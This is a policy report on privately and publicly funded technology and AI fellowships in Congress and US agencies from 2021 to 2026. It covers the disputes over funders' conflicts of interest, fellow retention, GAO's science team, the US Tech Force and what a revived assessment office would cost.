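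The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* goes further than the letter in two ways. It says agencies had completed every action in the order by April, while the letter refers only to those due within 180 days. It also says the administration may have been using the act to hire "Big Tech AI employees," but companies can't lend staff under the act. The letter names two officials for their past work at AI companies, Paul Christiano (OpenAI) and Tantum Collins (Google DeepMind), but doesn't claim that either was on an IPA assignment.

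### TechCongress's fellowship for agencies

The order also led TechCongress to recruit for agencies as well as Congress. Its AI Safety Fellowship would place several mid- to late-career technologists in agencies for a year, starting in August or September 2024. TechCongress named the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security as possible hosts.

TechCongress wanted people with at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science or a related field, though it told applicants that successful candidates might not meet every requirement. It still put more weight on technical training than the Open Philanthropy fellowship had in 2021. Fellows would help agency leaders carry out the order. They might prepare threat assessments, advise a chief AI officer, help engineers design automated tests of what AI models can do, or work on "red-teaming," in which people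 attack a system to find its weaknesses.

They would have to pass a federal background check, follow the conduct rules for federal employees, and sign TechCongress's usual statement that they had no conflict of interest.

TechCongress later renamed the program the AI Security Fellowship and replaced "safety" with "security" in most of the description, but the listed tasks barely changed. The description doesn't include any fellows' names or the number who started, so it is evidence of what TechCongress intended rather than of what agencies got.

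### After Trump revoked the order

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. Anyone who had started a one-year TechCongress placement on schedule was by then about five months into a job built around carrying out the order. The layoffs and hiring freeze that followed did more direct damage than the revocation, which didn't itself dismiss the people agencies had hired.

Einstein resigned in February. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) reported that she left by choice, after turning down the administration's deferred resignation offer. CISA had been hiring about five people for her team, but the layoffs and freeze stopped that. She was also still a probationary employee. New federal appointees generally have this status for a year or more, and it makes them easier to dismiss. Someone who moves from a fellowship into a federal job is therefore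 vulnerable if a new administration soon starts cutting staff.

CISA wouldn't discuss Einstein's departure but said it had "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" working on AI. Its website now marks her roadmap as archived. In November 2026, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that public discussions of Trump's AI task force had left the agency out, although the task force was supposed to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators, the organizations Einstein's office had been set up to advise. Einstein's resignation alone can't explain the agency's absence nearly two years later, but the role she had helped build for it had clearly shrunk.

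Biden's senior AI staff left with the administration. Most went to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. IPA assignees are supposed to return to a university when their assignments end, but the government then loses their experience unless they have trained someone who stays.

The Trump administration kept some of the structure, including the Chief AI Officers Council, which Biden's administration created to coordinate agencies' AI governance. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) compare the council under the two presidents and find that the Trump administration has focused on getting agencies to adopt AI faster. They expect uneven results across agencies.

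Technical staff have kept leaving under Trump. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, planned to leave, which would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. Trump had turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for his cost-cutting effort, and his administration later started the US Tech Force, its own program to recruit technologists. Nobody appears to have published how many of the 200-plus people hired in Biden's talent surge are still in government.

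## The dispute over who pays the fellows

Two Politico articles in late 2023 made the fellows' funding controversial. In October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon fellows and their links to Open Philanthropy. In December, Bordelon reported that technology companies were helping to pay for the AAAS AI cohort. Grant records and public biographies support most of what Politico reported about money and personal connections. The evidence that the money changed any fellow's work is much weaker, and no public document shows a funder telling a fellow what to do.

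### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and shouldn't draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He thought Horizon's fellows didn't meet this standard because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and he described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress."

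Politico listed the ties, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered some of them:

| Tie, as of October 2023 | Reply |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016 | None from Asana or OpenAI |
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Levine said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares |
| Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI | None from Asana or OpenAI |
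| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 | Moskovitz pledged to put any returns into his philanthropic work |
| Luke Muehlhauser, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board | Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | None on the record from Anthropic |

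Muehlhauser is the closest link between the fellowship and an AI company. Open Philanthropy made him its program officer for the fellowship in 2021, and by 2023 he was one of Anthropic's four directors. Directors are supposed to look after the company's interests even if they own no shares.

Levine called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were out to make money. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to nonprofits, to make advanced AI safer. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. Any gains from the stake now go to the charity instead of to him, and the charity can spend them on AI policy.

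Levine's and Moskovitz's replies are about money, and neither really answered Stretton's other objection, which was to funders with policy interests. Open Philanthropy had such interests whether or not anyone stood to profit. It had written in 2021 that it wanted to help more people work in areas where US policy overlapped with its own priorities.

Applied strictly, Stretton's rule would affect far more than Horizon. A scientific society that sponsors a fellow usually wants more money for its field, and a foundation that pays for a climate fellow probably has views on climate policy. Stretton had already considered what use an expert is to an office if the expert can't work on their own subject. Stretton told the House modernization committee in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to provide offices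 with free labor. This is close to the ethics rules, but an office that takes an AI expert mostly wants help with AI.

POGO had documented clearer conflicts before the AI fellowships existed. Its report *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes the case of Benjamin Reinke, who joined the staff of the Senate energy committee in 2016. The American Nuclear Society paid him $60,000 for the year. Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name for his work on a major energy bill, and he wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on it. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that became part of the bill. POGO didn't accuse the society of using him to manipulate the bill, and the society said it followed the rules and kept its fellows at arm's length.

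Critics of Horizon had no comparable evidence in 2023. They knew who had funded the fellows and where the fellows worked, but they couldn't show that a fellow had worked on a particular bill that would benefit the funder. The nearest case was Senator Blumenthal's fellow from OpenAI, but Horizon paid the salary, and no public evidence connects the fellow to the senator's licensing plan. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people who have worked at a big AI company don't necessarily support it, and some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

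### Disclosure of the original funder

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

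The evidence for deliberate concealment is weak. Open Philanthropy had announced the fellowship under its own name and published the first grant and the first class's biographies. Politico learned from Horizon's website that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI. The charge still grew as other writers repeated it. In the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) summarized the Politico article as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington."

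Skaggs was right, though, that the public couldn't see all of the money. Much of Horizon's later income came through accounts that keep the donor anonymous.

#### What the Senate's forms leave out

POGO found that the Senate's reports on fellows' outside pay don't have to show where the paying organization gets its money. Between 2017 and 2018, for example, the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent four fellows to Congress. Their forms correctly named the institute, but not the sponsors of its program, which included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. A Horizon fellow's form could likewise be accurate if it named Horizon but not Open Philanthropy.

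Some forms don't even name the organization that pays the fellow directly. Some fellows from other societies listed AAAS as their sponsor, although AAAS helps them find offices and doesn't pay them. Stretton gave the example of a fellow whose money came from IEEE-USA.

Many fellows filed neither of the two required forms. POGO compared the AAAS alumni directory with the Senate's records for 2008 to 2018 and found 230 Senate placements. Fellows had filed at least one form for 42 percent of these placements and both forms for 30 percent. By the 2017–2018 class, half had filed both. About 14 percent of the reports the Senate received from April 2016 to July 2018 left out the source of income.

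These figures predate the AI fellowships. Nobody appears to have published a similar check of the AI fellows who worked in the Senate in 2023, although the forms are public. When Stretton wrote his testimony, anyone who wanted to see the forms had to visit the Senate Office of Public Records in person. The House had no such forms.

POGO ran a small congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, so it isn't a neutral observer of these programs. It posted each fellow's stipend and host office online, along with an agreement that the fellow wouldn't work on anything that would benefit POGO. It also limited its contact with fellows to matters such as pay and paperwork. Stretton recommended these practices to other sponsors and said they hadn't been a burden.

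#### Moore's register

Travis Moore of TechCongress proposed a more direct solution two years before the Politico articles. Moore's *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) called for a public, regularly updated register of fellows and detailees, run by the House Clerk or the House's Chief Administrative Officer. For every fellow with outside pay, it would show:

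- the original source of the money
- any organizations the money passed through on the way
- the amount
- the office where the fellow works

This would have dealt with Skaggs's complaint, because the entry for a fellow paid with Open Philanthropy's money would have had to name the foundation as the original source and Horizon as the intermediary. Moore also wanted to make every fellowship program register annually and to bar former fellows from lobbying their host office for a year. He saw a practical use for the register too, since staff could use it to find out which fellow in another office knew about a technical subject.

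The House doesn't appear to have adopted it. Three months after Moore testified, the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress approved 20 recommendations, which it explained in *Recommendations to Increase Staff Capacity, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021). The two that dealt with fellows called for an office or coordinator to support internship and fellowship programs, and for clearer rules on lending fellows computers and phones. None of the 20 problems the committee set out to solve concerned who paid the fellows.

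The committee had also heard the idea from others. Six groups, including the National Taxpayers Union and the Taxpayer Protection Alliance, had asked House members to copy the Senate's disclosure rule in a 2016 letter, POGO's *Congress*. The request therefore had support on the right well before the argument over AI fellows. POGO's *Strengthening Congressional Committee Rules* also suggests that individual committees in both chambers require disclosure through their own rules.

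Moore's register would have been of limited use for tracking AI fellows. House officials would have run it, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Senate, where most of the known AI fellows worked in October 2023. Of the congressional offices in Politico's October article, only the House Science Committee would clearly have been included. The Senate could get most of the same information by adding a line for the original funder to its existing form, provided that offices filed it.

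### Catastrophic risk and present harms

The critics who worked on AI worried more about what Congress would pay attention to. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended the first AI Insight Forum in September 2023. She told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network focused on speculative dangers that were "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared lawmakers would neglect harms that AI systems were already causing, such as bias, misinformation, copyright violations and loss of privacy.

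Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, made a similar argument. He called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction" and compared the network to the one Eric Schmidt had built with his own money. He also thought Congress could concentrate on technology only briefly. "There's a sense that we get one shot," he said. If so, hearings about extinction leave less time for discrimination or privacy.

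RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is surely true, but Venkatasubramanian's point was about Congress, which has far less time for each subject.

Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals," and that Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's 2021 selection criteria undercut the claim about screening in the case of the first class, which Horizon counts as its own. Later evidence fits Zwetsloot's account better. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows' projects included checking AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. In 2025 a source close to Horizon told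 the Washington Examiner that the fellows' views varied widely, and that some had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI. Neither source is independent of Horizon, though readers can easily check published essays.

However, a program can affect the agenda without telling anyone what to think. Horizon decides that AI and biotechnology deserve fellows and that housing, for example, doesn't. It may also attract more applicants from effective altruist circles than from elsewhere. An opportunities board on the movement's website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks." The label is the board's, not Horizon's, but it helps explain how a program that doesn't screen for beliefs could still get many applicants who share the movement's views.

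The documents show that Open Philanthropy funded extensive work on catastrophic risk outside Congress. It gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized a May 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to other global dangers. It also gave RAND $5.5 million for research on advanced AI. RAND's Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that what he heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Romney's remark is better evidence of influence on a senator's thinking than anything public about a Horizon fellow, and Alstott was a think tank researcher testifying publicly.

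Congress's later record doesn't fit very well with the fear that talk of extinction would crowd out work on existing harms. In 2023 and 2024 it passed neither a licensing law nor a major law on algorithmic discrimination. Its main AI law for consumers since then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with fake intimate images, a harm that AI was already causing. Congress might have done more about bias or privacy if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it had failed for years to pass a broad privacy law before these fellows arrived.

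#### Would licensing have protected the largest companies?

Raji argued that few companies could afford to comply with a licensing system, so it would strengthen those already ahead, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies that already had vast resources, while startups and independent researchers could avoid those costs by building less dangerous systems.

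Both could be right about different companies. If only the most powerful models needed a license, a small firm building a modest system would pay nothing, as Levine said. But a firm trying to catch up with OpenAI would need a license just as it became a serious competitor, and OpenAI would already have lawyers and a safety staff. The result would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much a license cost. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework never became a bill, so there was no final text to judge by.

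OpenAI and Anthropic didn't agree on licensing either. OpenAI's Altman wanted it, but in June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." This weakens the idea that Open Philanthropy's network was pursuing a shared interest of the two companies.

Some people with Open Philanthropy funding did push for licensing. Jason Matheny of RAND recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, also advocated it after Open Philanthropy had given the center a grant for his work. RAND said that no funder could influence its conclusions. Both men argued for licensing in public under their own names, but the claim that Horizon fellows pushed for it inside Senate offices is still an inference.

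Raji said Open Philanthropy's network was far better organized and funded than the groups on the other side. In late September 2023, some of those groups, including Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, had held a briefing on AI and civil rights that Senator Cory Booker attended.

### Company money in the AAAS cohort

The financial conflict was more direct in the AAAS AI cohort because Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid for about a third of it. These funders were companies that AI policy could affect, rather than donors with investments in such companies.

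Bordelon quoted Sarah Myers West, managing director of the research nonprofit AI Now Institute, as saying that technology companies had a long record of using their money "to attempt to tilt the playing field." Stretton asked how people would react if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the banking committee. One of the six fellows, Serena Booth, worked for the Senate Banking Committee with money from AI companies.

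Craig Mundie, who came up with the cohort, said that good policy required talking to people who were building the technology, "not people that are opining on what people might be doing." AAAS, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all said the companies had no role in selecting or placing the fellows. But the cohort was unusual for AAAS, whose regular fellowship has extensive safeguards against corporate capture. Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, said the AI cohort had a "unique funding consortium."

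Two of the fellows later wrote about their work, and neither account suggests that they favored the companies. Booth proposed letting another federal regulator examine the firms that sell AI and cloud computing to financial companies, which could mean more scrutiny of Microsoft and Google. Kiri Wagstaff's main bill would have taught consumers about AI's limits. Two fellows out of six are too few to settle the question, and both chose what to publish. But their accounts are the only detailed evidence of what members of the cohort recommended, and critics haven't produced an example of a fellow favoring the companies.

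The connection to companies was even more visible at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, whose two technology fellows were "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation objected to the "corporate NASCAR-style logos." "Is it illegal? Probably not," he said. "Is it unethical? Almost certainly." Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices.

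TechCongress refuses corporate money, although LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman helped start it. Moore told Bordelon that fellows who understand technology can be "firmer checks on special interests." That is much easier to believe when no special interest is paying them, though Moore was describing the advantages of his own program. TechCongress has also received about $240,000 from Horizon, some of which may well have come originally from Moskovitz, so it can still benefit indirectly from a Facebook fortune while refusing money from the company.

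Refusing company money can also make a program slower to start. Moore spent most of 2015 raising enough money to begin, while Mundie wrote to friends who ran technology companies and helped get a cohort into the Senate within two months. An office that wanted an AI expert in October 2023 might reasonably have preferred an expert with some company funding to no expert at all.

Few people on either side thought outside funding was ideal. Graves considered fellowships "suboptimal" but useful as a stopgap while Congress wouldn't pay for permanent technical staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, also blamed Congress, saying "You get what you pay for." An aide to Senator Wyden, whose office had a fellow from the AAAS cohort, told Bordelon that more money for congressional staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped programs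 like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

### Criticism from the right after 2023

Most of the AI experts who criticized Horizon in 2023 wanted stronger rules for technology companies. From 2024 on, the loudest critics were Republicans and conservative publications that disliked the rules Biden had already made.

Senator Ted Cruz argued in his July 2024 letters to agencies, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), that large AI companies were advancing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. But his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee released, cited unnamed "critics" for its central claim that fellows were shaping policy to benefit their funders. Cruz asked for evidence more than he presented it. That September he also asked RAND to identify every employee, fellow, researcher, contractor and consultant who had worked with or for the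 federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). No such list appears to be public.

The Washington Examiner went further in its 2025 article on Horizon by looking at fellows' work. It found two profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls, a policy many effective altruists support. One fellow had supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, had gone to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them, and studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue in government.

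These profiles are the best documentary evidence that Horizon fellows worked on an issue that interests the movement behind their original funder. They don't show that anyone asked the fellows to support export controls, or that a different fellow in those offices would have acted differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for running export controls. National security hawks also favor the controls because they want to limit China's military use of AI, as the Examiner acknowledged.

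The article has the same problem when it implies a connection between Senator Jim Banks's Horizon fellow and the GAIN AI Act. It infers that connection from two facts, the placement and the bill, but Banks had plenty of reasons to limit chip sales to China without a fellow's advice.

Some of the evidence in these later articles was old. In 2025 the Examiner quoted a remark about AI staffers in Congress that Stretton had made to Politico two years earlier. Its April 2026 article on Ben Buchanan quoted Cruz's 2024 letters, which had relied on earlier critics. Buchanan's personnel records were new evidence. Still, the same accusation appearing in several outlets shouldn't count as several independent findings.

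By September 2026 the criticism had spread from fellowships to effective altruism as a whole. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous." A week later, *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026), published in the Examiner, described the movement as an "atheist religion" of the technology elite that was seeking influence over AI.

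The officials Forlini quoted attacked the movement's warnings about AI and its support for regulation, not the practice of lending fellows to Congress. Their attacks could still hurt Horizon, because most of the congressional placements the Examiner counted in 2025 were in Republican offices, which may now find it harder to defend taking a fellow from a program that effective altruists helped start.

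## Growth, turnover and Congress's own hiring, 2024 to 2026

The fellowships survived the dispute over their funding, and Horizon's program grew. But most TechCongress fellows left Congress when their terms ended, and no program appears to publish how many of its former fellows work in Congress now. Meanwhile, the government tried to build its own expertise. GAO expanded its science team, the Trump administration set out to recruit a thousand technologists a year, and one House member advertised a job devoted entirely to AI.

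### How large the programs are

By January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest cohort so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The 80-plus placements include fellows at think tanks, so fewer worked in government. Horizon wrote that its own staff capacity was the biggest obstacle to further growth.

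Horizon's larger figures cover other groups of people. The same advertisement says the fellowship has helped "100+" experts fill policy roles, which probably includes some of the 35 who were still in training. Horizon's figure of 150 people helped into policy can't be a count of fellows alone, because 80 and 35 add up to only about 115. It most likely also includes people who were never fellows but got other help from Horizon. Horizon advises job seekers and recommends candidates to employers, and it credits this work with "many dozens" of job changes. In 2025 it also started the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote program that gave its first 60 or so participants mentoring and about $400,000 in grants.

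Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists. That is far more than Horizon, which had made 15 congressional placements when the Washington Examiner counted them in 2025. But TechCongress has grown more slowly than it planned. It has added about 75 fellows since May 2022, when it expected to place about 120 with the help of new Knight Foundation money.

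TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 people, 15 of them with a host office. Ten of the 15 went to the House, including five to the personal offices of representatives as far apart politically as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Julie Fedorchak. In 2023, most of the known AI fellows worked in the Senate. Eight of the 15 have AI in their listed experience or interests, but the list doesn't describe their assignments, so it can't show whether Congress has more AI fellows than in 2023.

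TechCongress has also broadened its definition of a technologist. Khan writes that the program first looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience, but has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. For 2026 it sought applicants in climate, digital services, space and criminal justice. For 2027 it is focusing on climate and energy, government innovation, and how government funds and runs science. The total of nearly 140 therefore overstates how many AI specialists the program has brought to Congress.

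### How many fellows stay

In December 2023, Travis Moore gave Bordelon the clearest retention figures for any of these programs. He said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress but "just under a third" were able to, which means Congress was losing about half of those who wanted to stay. He blamed tight staff budgets.

Moore's figure fits the program's count from 2022, when Congress had kept about 20 of 65 fellows. If the rate has held, Congress has hired about 45 of the nearly 140 fellows. TechCongress wanted 60 technologists working in Congress by 2026, so it would have missed that goal even if none of the 45 had left.

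The few congressional conversions known by name include Chris Soghoian, Sunmin Kim and, almost certainly, Julia Pan. A conversion may not keep the expertise for long. Lisa Einstein, for example, left CISA about six months after becoming its chief AI officer. A count of conversions would also miss people like Joel Burke, who worked in Congress on two fellowships.

Horizon reports much higher numbers, but for a broader measure. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which says that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, gave an earlier figure of 100 percent.

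| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 2023 | Just under a third | TechCongress fellows able to stay in Congress |
| Founders Pledge, undated | 100 percent | Horizon fellows who had finished and stayed in "policy and public service roles" |
| Horizon's job advertisement, January 2026 | "A large majority" | Alumni who stay in policy and public service careers |
| Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort | Over 90 percent | Alumni who moved into full-time policy and government roles |

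A fellow who leaves a Senate committee for a think tank is probably a success by Horizon's measure but would count as a departure by Moore's. A think tank fellow who stays at the think tank would raise Horizon's rate without ever having worked in government. The 90 percent figure is decent evidence that the fellowship starts careers in policy, one of its original aims, but not that Congress or the agencies kept the people they trained.

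Horizon's "100% placement rate" is a separate measure, the share of fellows who find a host at the start. In the 2027 call, the figure is "nearly 100%."

### Can short terms build institutional memory?

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, which makes it almost impossible for lawmakers to build the lasting expertise that AI requires. He said Congress was bringing people in and "then they're rotating off," without really dealing with the problem.

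The CREATE AI Act, for example, returned in April 2026, nearly three years after it was introduced. A fellow who had helped with the original bill on a one-year term would have been gone for most of that time.

Fellows' work can still outlast them if permanent staff share it. Kiri Wagstaff wrote her AI literacy bill with permanent staff, and Senator Kelly's office revived part of it about nine months after she left. An office can also replace one fellow with another. Senator Wyden, a regular host, took another one from TechCongress in 2026. This gives the office steady technical help, but each new fellow has to learn how the office works.

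Zach Graves replied that fellowships are a stopgap, which assumes that Congress won't pay for permanent technical staff. He told Bordelon that TechCongress and AAAS help rebuild some of the expertise committees have lost.

Kosar and Graves mostly agree, and both would prefer permanent staff. In 2026 Kosar told Transformer that he considered privately funded fellowships broadly positive, especially if they persuaded technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress was relying on the technology industry for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." The stopgap argument was more convincing in 2023, when the demand for AI advice was new, than it is now that Congress has had three more years to hire people.

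Permanent jobs wouldn't solve the whole problem, because regular staff leave too. Changes in party control add to the turnover on committees, where most of the House's technical knowledge is. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, notes that the majority party hires most committee staff. Writing before the November elections, she expected Democrats to choose most of the House's few AI experts in 2027.

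### GAO's science and technology team

GAO has the largest group of technical experts that Congress built for itself in these years. Its science and technology team grew quickly after 2019 and had 116 people in 2021, according to GAO (2022). By July 2022, the team's members held 100 advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, including 32 doctorates. Transformer reported that the team had "more than 100" people in 2026, so it seems to have grown little, if at all, since 2021.

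By March 2025 the team had published 53 two-page explainers and 32 technology assessments, twice as many assessments as GAO had completed in the 17 years before the team existed. GAO also counted more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024. These are the closest thing GAO offers to a fellow's daily help, but there was only about one for every six members.

Kosar called the GAO team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. It can't fully replace fellows either. Its analysts can explain how a technology works, but they serve Congress as a whole, whereas a fellow can suggest bills that suit one senator's interests and help find cosponsors.

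In its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, GAO promises faster hiring of specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity (Will, October 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). But the agency has lost many people from its IT unit, so some of the new hires may only replace them.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration's OPM announced the US Tech Force, which is supposed to bring about 1,000 people a year into federal agencies for one or two years. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, compares this with the roughly 250 people hired in Biden's AI talent surge and the 70 in the US Digital Corps's last class, in 2024.

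OPM recruits and tests the candidates, but agencies hire them and pay them from their own budgets. Most of the candidates are early in their careers. Their managers come largely from about 30 partner companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Everyone in the program is a full-time federal employee and can't take outside pay, so people from the companies must resign or go on unpaid leave. This avoids the main complaint about privately funded fellows, but conflicts of interest are still possible. The program expects that participants will be able to keep stock that vests later, subject to review. A manager could then have a stake in a company that sells AI to the government.

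Hiring started slowly. By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work; by June, about 60 had. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said on November 17 that "just about 500 engineers" were working at agencies, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about how long onboarding takes. Another official wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring harder, and his agency temporarily put him on leave for it.

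Even at half its target, the Tech Force is about twice the size of Biden's talent surge. Its listed projects are tasks such as building applications, modernizing data and helping agencies use AI, so it isn't mainly a source of AI policy advice. LawAI notes that the list doesn't include testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, and suggests adding it. The program sends nobody to Congress.

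LawAI worries that the Tech Force's two-year terms may not change the permanent workforce, the same doubt Kosar has about congressional fellows. It recommends that the president give people who finish the program **non-competitive eligibility**, which would let agencies hire them for most permanent jobs without an open competition. Peace Corps volunteers already get this. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, reported in November on a House bill with a similar purpose. The first members of the first cohort started only a few months ago, so nobody can know yet how many will stay.

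### Representative Moran's AI fellow

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he would hire an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin reported that this appeared to be the first time a House member had directly recruited someone for their personal staff to work only on AI. The fellow will work alongside a legislative aide who covers AI among other subjects. According to Moran, every other office leaves AI to an aide who also covers other subjects.

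The qualification "directly recruited" matters because outside programs had already placed AI fellows in congressional offices, including one in the Senate whose only listed subject was AI. Moran is choosing the fellow himself instead of picking from a program's candidates. He wants experience in AI, policy research or national security, so the fellow may not be a technologist. The post also may not last, because it is a fellowship.

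Moran particularly needed the help. In June he introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he cosponsored another that would require them to be able to shut down their models. But he doesn't sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so he can't count on their staff to brief him. Many House members are in the same position. Irwin wrote that others were expected to create similar jobs, but this is only one post among 435 House offices.

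### Training for conservative staff

The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches AI policy to mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, but doesn't place them in new offices. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent was scarce in general, "but especially on the right."

This approach avoids part of the retention problem because participants have jobs to go back to. It probably can't give a legislative assistant the knowledge of a computer scientist like Wagstaff, but it may teach them which claims to question. The foundation also co-sponsors a program for more senior officials, the AI Policy Leadership Network, which Horizon says it launched. The network takes officials to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, which helps them learn what the companies are building but also gives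 the companies another chance to make their case.

### What a new assessment office would cost

In a May 2025 letter, 34 representatives led by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, asked for $6 million to restore the OTA, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Congress hadn't restored it by September 2026, when Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* called for rebuilding the office as a source of advice independent of the industry.

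The $6 million would pay for only a small start. Transformer reports that the OTA's last budget, about $22 million, would be $45 million in today's money, and Graves thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million a year.

For comparison, Horizon's 2027 call offers a regular fellow a $130,000 salary, $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving, for a total of up to $153,000.

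| Option | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| One Horizon fellow | $153,000 |
| 35 Horizon fellows | $5.4 million |
| Takano's request for the OTA | $6 million |
| The OTA's last budget, in today's money | $45 million |
| One fellow for each of the 535 members of Congress | $82 million |
| Graves's estimate for a new office | Nearly $100 million |

These figures are minimum costs for the fellows because they leave out recruitment, training and administration. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first class came to $191,000 per fellow, when salaries were lower. Horizon pays junior fellows less and senior fellows more.

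Fellows look cheap compared with an assessment office mainly because there are so few of them. For the price of Graves's office, Congress could put a technologist in every member's office and have money left over. Those technologists would give quick answers and help with bills, but they wouldn't produce a shared body of published research. An assessment office would produce that research but not the quick answers or help with bills, though it wouldn't have to be as slow as the OTA's critics remember. Germany kept its equivalent, which helped its parliament publish a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release.

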